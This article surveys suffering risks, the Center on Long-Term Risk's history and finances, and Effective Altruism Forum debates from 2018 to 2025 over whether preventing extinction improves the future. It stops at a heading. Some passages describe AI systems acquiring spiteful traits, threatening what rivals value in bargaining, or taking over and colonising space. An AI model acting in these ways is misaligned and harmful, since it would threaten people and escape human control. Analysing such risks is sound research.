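# Suffering risks on the Effective Altruism Forum and the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk

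## What suffering risks are and what the Center on Long-Term Risk does

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The term comes from debates about the long-term future, and most s-risk scenarios involve a civilisation that has spread beyond Earth and can create far more minds than Earth has ever held. Writers on the subject discuss advanced artificial intelligence more often than any other cause. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small charity in London, does research meant to reduce s-risks. Much of the argument over its aims has taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible.

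Definitions of s-risks differ on what makes suffering "cosmically significant". The common definition requires much more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. Lukas Gloor, a researcher whose work on s-risks CLR has published, instead requires the suffering to be significant relative to the expected future suffering that present action could influence. If that expected suffering were a million times Earth's total so far, an event that added twice Earth's total would be an s-risk on the common definition but negligible on Gloor's. Gloor's definition suits someone deciding where to put effort, but its threshold depends on the forecast, so two people with different expectations can disagree about whether the same event qualifies. The EA Forum's *S-risk* page uses a looser phrase, suffering "on an astronomical scale", which fits either definition.

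Neither definition mentions happiness. Gloor gives the example of a future with an astronomically large population in which 99% of beings are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. Even if the population were only a trillion, that 1% would be ten billion beings, more than all the people alive today. The suffering makes this future an s-risk, though many people would call it very good and worth bringing about. People with almost any moral view would welcome helping the 1% without affecting anyone else, but only those concerned strongly or exclusively with suffering would welcome preventing the whole future, happiness included.

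### How AI could cause suffering on this scale

As far as anyone knows, suffering exists today only on Earth. Writers on s-risks describe three main ways advanced AI could cause suffering beyond it: indifference, conflict and malice.

Suffering risks can arise from indifference, without any ill will. A future economy might run on vast numbers of software agents and simulations, and if some of them can feel, their operators may have no reason to care. Factory farming is the usual precedent, since the animals' suffering is a by-product of producing cheap food. The scale would be larger with software, which is easy to copy. This scenario depends on the disputed premise that software can be sentient.

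Conflict between AI systems could cause suffering through threats. Two powerful systems with different goals may have to bargain, and one way to win is to threaten whatever the other side values. Besieging armies have offered to spare a city's civilians in return for surrender, and an AI system whose opponent cares about people would have a similar motive to threaten people. A side whose threat succeeds doesn't have to carry it out, so the harm comes when bargaining fails, for example because both sides have committed in advance not to give way.

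Malice covers cases where someone wants the suffering for its own sake, out of sadism, hatred of an outgroup or a desire for retribution. Twentieth-century dictators with such motives caused immense suffering using ordinary technology, and advanced AI might let a cruel ruler hold power for far longer. An AI system might also acquire spiteful traits during training. According to Giving What We Can's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page, CLR finds conflict and malevolence, which it groups as "agential" risks, particularly worrisome. This is plausibly because an agent trying to cause harm, or to threaten it credibly, will look for efficient ways to do so, while suffering that is a by-product of some other purpose is limited to what that purpose requires.

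A related worry is a near miss, in which an AI's goals come close to human values but are wrong in a way that could produce more suffering than unrelated goals would. An AI that almost shared human values might keep great numbers of sentient beings alive in conditions it had misjudged, while one with unrelated goals might have little use for them.

Gloor concedes that each specific pathway may be unlikely, but points out that only one has to occur and that people tend to underestimate such combined probabilities. If there were ten independent pathways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.6%. Gloor also doubts that humanity's record of improvement is very reassuring, because wars and famines may follow a power law, in which a few enormous events cause most of the deaths. If they do, a calm period is little evidence about how bad the worst case could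 be. Both points are good reasons not to be complacent, but they don't give us a probability, because nobody has data for the individual pathways and many of them would share causes.

### Neighbouring risks and the ethics behind the priority

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk is broader and also includes anything that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would be both kinds of catastrophe, but not an s-risk. A permanent tyranny over many planets of miserable people would be an existential catastrophe and an s-risk, even though humanity survived. Max Daniel, now a CLR trustee, called s-risks "the worst existential risks" in the title of a 2017 talk. That description fits the tyranny, but it doesn't fit Gloor's 99% future well, because a civilisation in which nearly everyone flourishes has hardly lost most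 of its potential.

How much priority s-risks deserve depends partly on ethics. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering compared with creating happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) takes such a view, writing on its *About us* page that suffering, especially extreme suffering, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". CLR's concern extends to animals and possible artificial minds. It is also committed to value pluralism and to cooperating with people who hold other views.

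Gloor's own terms classify value systems by what they recommend in practice. Downside-focused views favour making bad futures less likely, and upside-focused views favour making very good futures more likely. The classification depends on facts as well as values. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally will be upside-focused if very good futures are easier to bring about than bad ones are to prevent, but pessimism about the future can make the same person downside-focused.

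Two imagined futures illustrate the difference. In what Gloor calls "business as usual", Earth continues indefinitely with its current poverty, illness and factory farms, and suffering never spreads beyond it. In "astronomical suffering", space colonisation leads to a vast population in which 90% suffer moderately and 10% suffer severely or unbearably, with little or no happiness. In the example, each future has a 10% probability. A paradise project would turn every business-as-usual future into one free of suffering. A prevention project would lower the probability of astronomical suffering by one percentage point and raise the probability of business as usual by the same amount.

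We can compare the two projects by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let S be the suffering in business as usual, and suppose the worse future contains N times as much. The paradise project then prevents 0.10 × S in expectation, and the prevention project prevents 0.01 × (N − 1) × S. The prevention project prevents more suffering whenever N is greater than 11, a threshold that a future spread across many planets would easily exceed.

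The calculation counts only suffering. Someone who also values the happiness of a paradise, especially one that spans galaxies, can rank the projects in the opposite order without making an arithmetic error. People divide in the same way over a flawed paradise in which 1% of lives are constant misery. On upside-focused views, it is close to perfection; on weakly downside-focused views, it is near business as usual; and on strongly downside-focused views, it is well towards astronomical suffering. Gloor went on to argue that people with downside-focused views have little reason to prioritise preventing extinction, which proved far more contentious.

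### The Center on Long-Term Risk

CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page. Volunteers did all the work in the first year, and expenses in 2014 were $28,422, according to CLR's *Transparency* page. For most of its early years, CLR was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. CLR's operations moved to an independent UK charity at the end of 2021. The Effective Altruism Foundation has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024 and stopped operating in 2025, after passing donations on to CLR.

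Jesse Clifton stepped down as CLR's Executive Director in January 2025, and Tristan Cook took over as Managing Director and Mia Taylor as Research Director. Taylor left that August. Cook stayed on, with Niels Warncke leading the empirical research, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Because of the departures, CLR scaled back its work on building a community of s-risk researchers to essentials. In November 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page listed nine staff, four research affiliates and six trustees, including Clifton and Taylor.

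The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now has two research streams, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The first is on personas, the bundles of correlated traits, such as spitefulness or honesty, that a language model displays. The second is on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, an agent might adopt a surrogate goal so that others threaten that goal instead and do less harm if they carry out their threats. CLR also runs a summer fellowship, which took eight people in 2026, and a grant fund, which made three grants worth £128,874 in 2024. CLR keeps a good deal of its strategic research private, so outsiders can judge only part of its output.

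The table below combines income and spending from the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry with employee numbers from OpenCharities' *Center on Long-Term Risk* page. The last row comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* (2025).

| Year | Income | Spending | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38m | £1.72m | 15 |
| 2023 | £3.04m | £2.01m | 13 |
| 2024 | £2.31m | £2.36m | 17 |
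| 2025 (budget) | £1.97m | £1.50m | – |

CLR planned a much smaller budget for 2023 than for 2022, citing a funding shortfall, but the charity ended 2023 with a surplus of about £1.04 million. Its recorded spending also rose from 2022 to 2023, though 2022 is a poor baseline because operations were still moving over from Switzerland.

The drop in spending planned for 2025 was also smaller than it looks, because the budget leaves out depreciation and the grant fund. With both removed from 2024 as well, spending falls from about £1.94 million to £1.50 million, and cheaper premises account for all of the fall. CLR gave up its office lease at the end of 2024. Rent, maintenance and restoring the building cost about £717,000 that year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024). CLR budgeted £153,000 for office costs in 2025. It budgeted £880,000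 for staff, slightly more than the £857,000 it spent in 2024 but well below the £1.26 million to £1.70 million it had allowed for 2024 in its *Budget* (2024).

CLR sought $400,000 for 2026 to pay for new hires and computing and to keep twelve months of reserves. As of early December 2026, its latest annual review was from December 2025, and its latest published budget was for 2025.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) depends heavily on institutional funders, and grants made up about 92% of its donation income in 2024. It names Macroscopic Ventures, Community Foundation Ireland, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among these funders. Macroscopic has the closest ties to CLR. Jonas Vollmer co-founded both organisations and sat on CLR's board in 2024, and CLR has advised Macroscopic on its grants in the past. Vollmer is now an adviser to CLR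 and is no longer listed among its trustees. Macroscopic gave away around $30 million in 2025 and has invested in early funding rounds of the AI developer Anthropic, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page.

The other specialist organisation is the Center for Reducing Suffering. Its co-founder Tobias Baumann, who wrote a 2022 book on s-risks, is also a CLR trustee. The Center for Reducing Suffering runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks and publishes introductions to suffering-focused ethics. CLR focuses more on technical work on AI.

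### The Effective Altruism Forum

Anyone can register and post on the Forum. Readers comment on posts and vote them up or down, and each post has a score. According to the Forum's s-risk page, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, has rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area", meaning one that might rank among the top global problems after closer study. The posts listed there come from staff of the two specialist bodies, researchers at the Sentience Institute (which studies the moral standing of animals and AI), independent writers, and students asking for career advice. Some regular authors follow written guidelines from 2019 on discussing s-risks in public.

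Scores on the forum vary widely. David Althaus's 2020 post on malevolent actors such as dictators has 353 points and 96 comments, while a 2023 post that named infinite torture as the highest-priority threat has minus 39 points. Votes measure how a self-selected readership received a post, and these readers clearly preferred a careful treatment of a concrete danger to alarm.

CLR posts its annual reviews, fundraisers, fellowship calls and leadership news on the Forum, and says it also publishes research there and on the related site LessWrong. These posts get little discussion. None of those listed under CLR's own account has more than three comments, and its research agenda on SPIs, which Anthony DiGiovanni posted in April 2026, has none. Disputes over fundamentals have drawn far more. A 2017 post on why the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach has 76 comments, and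 a 2022 essay on why humanity's future may not be good has 119.

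## Does preventing extinction make the future better? The exchange of 2018 to 2022

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that any effort to secure a long and happy future also raises the chance of a long and miserable one, because it may make the future long without making it happy. In 2018, Gloor published a downside-focused case against prioritising extinction risk. That December, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that reducing the risk does good on most moral views. Anthony DiGiovanni, who later posted CLR's research agenda on SPIs, answered them in 2021, and five newcomers to the subject published a further critique in 2022.

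### Gloor's argument

Gloor's example, which gives business as usual and astronomical suffering a 10% probability each, can be extended to extinction. Suppose humanity is about to die out, and saving it would lead to each of those two futures with 10% probability and to futures without suffering with 80% probability. Let S be the suffering if things continue as today, and N how many times more suffering the astronomical future contains. Saving humanity then adds 0.10 × S + 0.10 × N × S of expected suffering. If N is a million, the total is about 100,000 × S, nearly all of it from the astronomical future. Someone who also values happiness would have to include any good in the other 80% of futures, which could easily reverse the result.

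Gloor separates s-risks "by action", in which our descendants cause the suffering, from s-risks "by omission", in which they fail to prevent suffering that would exist anyway. If humanity dies out, it can't colonise space, and nearly all s-risks by action disappear. S-risks by omission remain, but the observable universe looks empty, and only a civilisation with firmly compassionate values would do much about them. Gloor concludes that people with downside-focused views have more to lose than to gain from space colonisation.

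Preventing a pandemic or nuclear war is not necessarily bad on those views, because few such disasters would kill everyone. Gloor estimates a chance of about 80–93% that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay space colonisation. That leaves a 7–20% chance that colonisation would never happen, though Gloor gives 10–20%. Gloor infers that preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation 10–20% more likely, but that holds only if one would otherwise have occurred. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10%, the effect would be about a tenth as large.

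Survivors might also rebuild with worse values or in a more hostile world. Gloor thought this more likely than not, but tentatively judged that it didn't outweigh the added chance of colonisation. The balance is closer than that suggests. Let r be the chance of recovery, and suppose a rebuilt civilisation would cause k times as much suffering as ours. The catastrophe then leads to r × k times the suffering of our present course, so preventing it reduces suffering whenever k is greater than 1/r. With Gloor's range for r, that threshold is between about 1.08 and 1.25. Even for someone who counts only suffering, prevention would therefore be good if a rebuilt civilisation were just 8–25% worse than ours, and nobody can estimate k that precisely.

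When a reader questioned the high chance of recovery, Gloor admitted to relying mostly on the views of people who had studied the matter. Gloor added that survivors would still have domesticated crops and metals that had already been mined, and that slow growth could make up for a lack of fossil fuels.

Gloor was slightly more confident that helping civilisation rebuild after a collapse would increase s-risks, since colonisation would then start from worse conditions. One example was work on alternate foods for use after a catastrophe. A reader replied that these foods would mainly make a collapse less likely, so AI would lock in less of the resulting nastiness. This is a good reply because the same project can have opposite effects on s-risks depending on whether it prevents a collapse or only speeds recovery.

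### The exception for AI, and near misses

Gloor treats AI alignment, giving AI systems the goals we want them to have, as an exception. A pandemic that ended humanity would also end its technology, but a misaligned superintelligence would probably colonise space for its own purposes. It would be indifferent to any suffering in the software and simulations it ran. An AI with compassionate goals would run fewer or coarser simulations and accept some loss of efficiency. Alignment could therefore reduce both extinction risk and s-risks.

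Alignment research makes success more likely, but it also makes the remaining failures more likely to be near misses, in which an AI's goals are close to ours. Designers might, for example, lock in a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds, then fill the future with simulated nature for its beauty. Even a fully successful design could have bad effects if cruel people chose its goals, or if rival AIs threatened what it was built to value.

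Gloor expects most flawed attempts at alignment to cause about as much suffering as an AI with unrelated goals, but thinks the worst could cause more. Gloor concludes that alignment work is neutral or slightly positive if researchers give such outcomes little attention, and strongly positive if they give them a lot. Gloor favours AI systems that let people correct them, and advises against trying to build the full set of human values into early designs. When a reader asked whether anyone had assigned probabilities to these outcomes, Gloor said not in any principled way. The near-miss argument is therefore more useful for choosing between kinds of alignment work than for judging whether alignment as a whole reduces suffering.

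DiGiovanni later suggested, very tentatively, that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than human colonisers. If that is right, someone who counts only suffering has much less reason to treat AI as an exception. Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that colonisation guided by human values would be better according to nearly all moral views.

### What our descendants would want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, whose work the Centre for Effective Altruism funded, added up happiness and suffering on a single scale. They first considered a future in which today's world simply spreads into space, with its people, farms and wild animals. In their model, this future is good if each being's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but bad if it is weighted by the square root of that number, which gives insects and other small animals more relative weight.

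They put more trust in an argument about preferences. Future agents may want what we would want after long reflection, things we have no view about, or exactly what we would consider bad. There are far more ways to differ from us than to want the opposite of what we want. An AI that cared only about making paperclips, for instance, would not wish to cause misery. If some powerful agents create happiness on purpose and hardly any create misery on purpose, the good futures should contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue.

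Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents' side effects on powerless beings would be neutral on average. This assumption is the weak point, as factory farming shows. A commenter objected that indifference to chickens has led to severe confinement, disease and breeding that causes chronic pain. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, raises a similar worry about digital minds that we might view mainly as tools. Brauner replied to the commenter that such minds could still have good lives overall, but conceded that the argument from preferences had never carried much weight.

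DiGiovanni's main reply is a moral objection to ranking worlds by their total happiness minus suffering. One hypothetical world has 10 billion people with wonderful lives, each worth +100. Another has 100 billion people in torment, each at −100, and a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, each at +0.01. Once that population passes 1.1 quadrillion, the second world has the higher total and so counts as better. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering a few times more weight doesn't avoid it, because a larger population would still give the second world the higher total. DiGiovanni therefore defends views on which no amount of happiness can compensate for sufficiently intense suffering.

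Such views also have an awkward consequence, since they can favour a mediocre world over a near-utopia with a minute chance of one terrible experience. DiGiovanni replies that simply adding up happiness and suffering has a similar problem with tiny chances of enormous happiness. DiGiovanni also cites a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which shows that five plausible principles about populations can't all be true, so every view must give up at least one. A commenter points out that the theorem assumes a finite series of small steps can turn a wonderful life into a terrible one, and that someone who denies this can keep all five principles.

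DiGiovanni also replies that suffering is simpler to produce than value. Many people think a good future needs several things at once, such as freedom, knowledge and real relationships, while intense pain is very bad by itself. On this view, a future that fell short of the ideal could contain a lot of disvalue and little value. DiGiovanni concedes that this argument works less well for people who think simple pleasure can cancel simple pain.

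Gloor gave the best answer in the comments on the 2018 post. Gloor wrote that, at the extremes, very good outcomes seem much more likely than very bad ones, because a civilisation would try to bring about the good ones, while the bad ones require things to go wrong in specific ways. But Gloor also estimates that a near-ideal future is about 40 times less likely than a colonised future with much less happiness. The two judgements are compatible if near-ideal futures are unlikely and the very worst ones are even less likely.

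We might hope to leave the decision to wiser descendants, who could choose not to colonise space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use invented numbers to show the limits of this hope. They assume that after reflection we are equally likely to hold a suffering-focused or a balanced view, and that good and indifferent agents are equally likely to control the future. On the suffering-focused view, colonisation is worth −100 under indifferent agents and −10 under good ones. On the balanced view, it is worth −5 under indifferent agents and +100 under good ones. The average is −3.75. If good agents would cancel colonisation whenever it was bad, the −10 would become 0, but the average would rise only to −1.25, because indifferent agents would still colonise and the −100 would remain. Gloor and DiGiovanni also think the argument for leaving the decision to our descendants is weak.

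### Other colonisers

If humanity dies out, another species might evolve on Earth and colonise space, or extraterrestrials might colonise the regions we would have. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the values of such colonisers to be further from ours, and guess that the chance of such colonisation is 30%. This matters most to pessimists, who cannot assume that extinction leads to an empty universe.

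DiGiovanni states what a pessimist would have to believe for preventing human extinction to reduce expected suffering. Let p be the probability that nonhumans colonise space after human extinction, and suppose their colonisation would cause x times as much suffering as ours. Extinction then leads to p × x times as much expected suffering as human colonisation, so preventing it reduces suffering only if x > 1/p. If p were 25%, a figure chosen only for illustration, nonhuman colonisation would have to be more than four times as bad as ours, and if p were 30%, more than 3.3 times as bad.

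The true threshold is higher, because the newcomers would start millions or billions of years later and reach less of the universe. If they reached half as much as humans would, the illustrative figure of four would become eight. The model Brauner and Grosse-Holz use also makes the condition hard to meet for someone who counts only suffering. It assumes that nonhumans would create no more value and disvalue in total than humans. Even if nonhumans created nothing but suffering, they could create more than four times as much of it as humans only if humans would create more than three units of value for each unit of disvalue.

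We have only one technological species to judge from. Humans have widened their moral concern over time, but they have also built factory farms. A commenter suggested that the species that spread furthest would be those that valued life whatever its quality, which would make a large x more plausible. DiGiovanni found this reasonable but doubted that evolution would produce such single-minded creatures. Another commenter noted that our descendants might meet these expansionists and fight them, or face threats of torture from them. The first commenter replied that compassionate colonisers would be especially vulnerable to such threats, so having better values than other species might not reduce suffering.

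### Rescuing beings elsewhere

The universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer an estimate for someone who cares only about reducing disvalue, and call its inputs wild guesses:

- There is a 20% chance that, with more knowledge and reflection, we would find the universe already full of things that matter morally.
- In that case, altruists would spend 25% of their resources on reducing existing disvalue.
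- Future agents would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones, such as sadism.

Anti-altruistic effort is then about 1/40, or 2.5%, of the combined total. Rescue is 20% × 25% × 97.5%, or about 5%. Humanity's survival would relieve about twice as much disvalue as it created, assuming a unit of effort is as effective at relieving disvalue as at creating it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, since rescuers might run out of suffering to relieve.

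DiGiovanni accepted the other inputs but thought a ratio of 10:1 was the most anyone could justify, because many well-meaning agents would want to spread life and would increase suffering as a by-product. At 10:1, created disvalue rises to about 10% and rescue falls to 4.5%, so survival does more harm than good. The two sides balance at 20:1. Halving the 20% chance would also bring the original estimate down to break-even, so small changes to untestable guesses are enough to decide the result.

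The case for rescuing wild animals on Earth is less speculative. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through technology, notes that only humans or their successors could help them. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest suffering-focused arguments for human survival, but fears that humans would spread wildlife instead. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals would add about as much expected suffering as Earth's wildlife endures now.

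### Catastrophes short of extinction

Work on pandemics and nuclear war also prevents disasters that humanity would survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such disasters could interrupt moral progress and lead to a reckless race to build AI. They estimate that preventing them has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction. They acknowledge that others disagree, for example the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a rebuilt civilisation to recover most of its potential for good.

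DiGiovanni agrees that a damaged world could be more dangerous, but doubts that this is a reason to work on extinction in particular. The projects that reduce extinction risk most efficiently are unlikely to be the best at preventing smaller disasters. The argument also gives little reason to work on AI alignment, because a misaligned AI is more likely to cause complete extinction than a partial collapse. Anyone who mainly wants a more stable and cooperative world could work on that directly.

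### The critique of 2022

Five people wrote the 2022 critique for a challenge run by Training for Good, in which teams looked for faults in an established position. They had committed to the critical side before doing much research. One of them argued that there is no proof that happiness and suffering correspond to ordinary finite numbers, so a rational person could refuse a week of the worst torture no matter how much happiness was offered in return. The argument relied on three possible attitudes to that trade. A commenter pointed out that the list omitted a fourth, which is to accept the trade while believing that a rational person would refuse it.

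The authors then gave their own credences that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. One said 85%, another 55% assuming classical utilitarianism, and a third 50%. A fourth said 95% for extinction caused by AI and 75% for other causes. The fifth gave 30% for a hypothetical button that lowered extinction risk and changed nothing else, but 75% for actual efforts as a whole, mostly because AI alignment also reduces s-risks. These credences are for different claims, so an average would mean little. Most of the team ended up leaning towards the claim that reducing extinction risk is positive, although they had set out to criticise it.

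In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, reviewed arguments on both sides. Anthis concluded that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive", and prioritized improving the quality of the future over increasing its population.

### Where the disagreement is moral and where it is factual

The argument from our descendants' preferences depends heavily on ethics, because it succeeds only if deliberately created happiness can make up for suffering. Better forecasts won't persuade someone who thinks it can't. The arguments about other colonisers, rescue and smaller catastrophes mostly compare one amount of suffering with another, so evidence on them could change the mind of someone who gives happiness no weight. Brauner told Anthis in 2018 that these three arguments were the stronger ones, and ranked rescue first.

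Many people hold views in between. Gloor roughly counts a view as downside-focused if it holds that preventing extreme suffering matters at least 100 times, or perhaps 1,000 times, as much as creating the best possible happiness. Below that threshold, the answer depends more on how good the future is likely to be. Moral uncertainty should move a committed suffering-focused thinker towards preventing extinction and, as DiGiovanni notes, move someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally away from it.

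Even if preventing extinction is good, other work may be better. Brauner was more confident that preventing extinction does good than that it is the best thing to work on. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in 2025, according to the LessWrong post *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*. If the risk of extinction is 20%, removing it completely raises the expected value of the future by a quarter. Doubling the value of a future in which we survive would add four times as much.

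### Why the suffering-focused authors don't want to raise extinction risk

Forum readers have asked why someone who expects the future to be bad shouldn't try to bring extinction about. Gloor and DiGiovanni both reject the idea. Gloor estimates that a catastrophe would most likely leave survivors who would rebuild, perhaps with worse values. DiGiovanni warns that such attempts could increase other catastrophic risks and would discredit the cause of reducing suffering.

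Their other reasons would apply even if an attempt were certain to succeed. Almost everyone wants humanity to continue, for their own sake and their families' as well as for moral reasons, and Gloor thinks morality includes respecting other people's goals. Both authors also take seriously that their ethics may be mistaken. DiGiovanni notes that raising the risk of extinction would be seriously wrong on most duty-based moral views, but working on a different problem would not be.

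In the comments, Gloor imagined two altruists who agree that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is hopeful about the future, and the other has become pessimistic after reading new arguments. If the pessimist were entitled to sabotage the optimist's work, the optimist would be entitled to do the same, and both would be worse off. Gloor instead accepted preventing extinction as part of a fair compromise between value systems, and asked that some effort go to reducing s-risks in return.

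## Conducting the disagreement in public: the 2019 guidelines and the 2025 debate week

In 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which then ran CLR, drew up guidelines for people who write about astronomical suffering. It worried that someone who reads that the future will be bad might conclude that it would be good to end it. Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote a matching set for people who write about existential risk. In 2025, the Forum invited all its users to vote on whether preventing extinction should come first.

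### The two sets of guidelines

*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) describes three beliefs that are dangerous in combination. The first is that the future will probably contain more bad than good. The second is that people should maximise expected value as they judge it, regardless of common-sense morality or what anyone else thinks. The third is that people should take their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them. EAF already argued against disregarding common-sense morality and regarded taking ideas seriously as central to effective altruism, so it chose to reduce advocacy for pessimism.

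The guidelines are for effective altruists who work to reduce suffering in the long-term future. They cover all public communication, from scholarly publications to personal blogs and social media, and make four requests:

- Avoid leading readers to contemplate causing extinction, and write about practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how the future could be bad overall.
- Include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views and, where appropriate, mention that many effective altruists accept them.
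- Promote cooperation and compromise between people with different values.
- Use graphic descriptions of suffering only where the main point needs them, and put them in context.

Vollmer and colleagues ask authors to reconsider publishing a text if its core idea is that raising extinction risk is praiseworthy, or if it suggests ways to do so. Researchers can still share such drafts privately. If an author can't reconcile cooperation with honesty, Vollmer and colleagues put honesty first.

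The reasons were partly practical. Vollmer and colleagues thought that an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and that mistrust could shut suffering-focused researchers out of AI alignment work. They hoped cooperation would bring joint retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors.

*Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) mainly addresses organisations that write about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Five organisations, including 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, and four researchers, including MacAskill, endorsed it. Beckstead asks writers to acknowledge that humanity could avoid extinction and still have a future with great suffering, and to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as the assumption that future lives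 will be good on average.

Beckstead asked authors to discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms if they are comfortable doing so, think it could help and have a receptive audience. He put this request in bold because it was especially important to EAF. He also put truth before cooperation, and didn't want anyone to treat an idea as more plausible than they think it is.

Both documents reject serious violence in the name of doing good, in nearly identical words, and ask readers to report anyone who advocates it. The rule is narrow. In Beckstead's examples, robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause breaks it, but lying to a charity's donors doesn't, because lying isn't violent.

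### Were the requests equal?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's review of 2019 thought the trade was unequal. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally should already care about s-risks, so they give up little by mentioning them. But suffering-focused authors had to present arguments against their own moral views. Anyone who thought it important to promote those views might see the arrangement as a loss, even if it brought more attention to s-risks.

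EAF replied that both sets of guidelines ask authors to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's main concerns while representing their own views honestly. It also thought that balanced arguments would persuade more people in effective altruism. The commenter still saw a difference but accepted that the arrangement might be fair.

The texts support part of the objection. Vollmer and colleagues ask some authors to reconsider publishing at all, while Beckstead asks no one to hold back an argument. But Beckstead does ask for more than a mention of s-risks. He asks authors to flag the assumption that future lives will be good on average, and an author who does this admits that the case for survival depends on that assumption.

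The commenter also asked whether people could still argue publicly against working on extinction risk. EAF replied that this seemed fine. It was more wary of advocacy for voluntary human extinction, which it thought might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing.

EAF had sent its guidelines to the most active authors. It admitted that it should have published them sooner and sought feedback more systematically. EAF planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and said it might drop them if they worked badly. It is unclear whether anyone still uses them.

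### Knutsson's questions about Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years in 2019, and Beckstead was one of the grant's investigators. Simon Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who writes about suffering-focused ethics, asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines and whether it had encouraged any grantee not to write favourably about the idea that the future will be bad. By Knutsson's account, a communications officer replied twice that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its page about the grant.

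Knutsson (2019) put similar questions to Stefan Torges, EAF's co-executive director, who co-wrote the guidelines. One was whether Beckstead had wanted the guidelines to recommend his own doctoral thesis, which they list among the opposing views that writers could cite. According to Knutsson, Torges first said he couldn't share further information, and then that EAF wasn't interested in engaging on the issue.

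The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote in its review that it had worked with Beckstead to develop the guidelines, and in a footnote to its own set, it credited him with the examples about violence. EAF also expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and cited the Open Philanthropy grant as an example.

These documents don't show that the grant was conditional. Knutsson inferred from a conversation that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. Knutsson also believed that the guidelines bound everyone EAF employed or funded. They are worded as advice, except on violence, where EAF promised to take action. Staff and grantees may still have felt obliged to follow advice from the organisation that paid them.

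### The debate week's statement and vote

The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* ran from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users debated the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of ...". They placed their avatars on a banner that ran from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and could attach a comment.

Five invited guests also answered questions for two hours on the first day, in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). That written discussion drew 154 comments and the general thread drew 175, according to the index of posts in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025).

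The Forum's round-up, *Best of*, showed the final vote as an image of the banner rather than as figures. Each comment in the thread showed its author's first and latest vote, but a bug briefly changed the votes shown on everyone's comments whenever anyone changed their vote. Some users reported changing their minds. One became less opposed to the statement after an exchange about AI alignment, and another found the answer much less clear after realising they had misread the question.

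Toby Tremlett, the organiser, counted preventing irreversibly bad futures, including ones full of suffering, as part of the second option, improving the future's value. Someone who puts s-risks first should then disagree with the statement, but so should someone who expects a happy future and wants to make it near-perfect. Since both belong on the same side, even an exact count of the votes would show little about support for work on s-risks.

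The definition of extinction made the result even harder to interpret. Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. If AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation, that would count as survival. One voter, William Kiely, ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Owen Cotton-Barratt applied it and disagreed, though he still thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention.

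Tremlett considered defining extinction to include a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagree about what has moral value would then also disagree about what counts as extinction. MacAskill suggested comparing four aims instead: ensuring that there is any future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. This comparison would have suited the s-risk debate better, because work to prevent conflict between AI systems could improve a future controlled by either humans or AI.

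### What the guests argued

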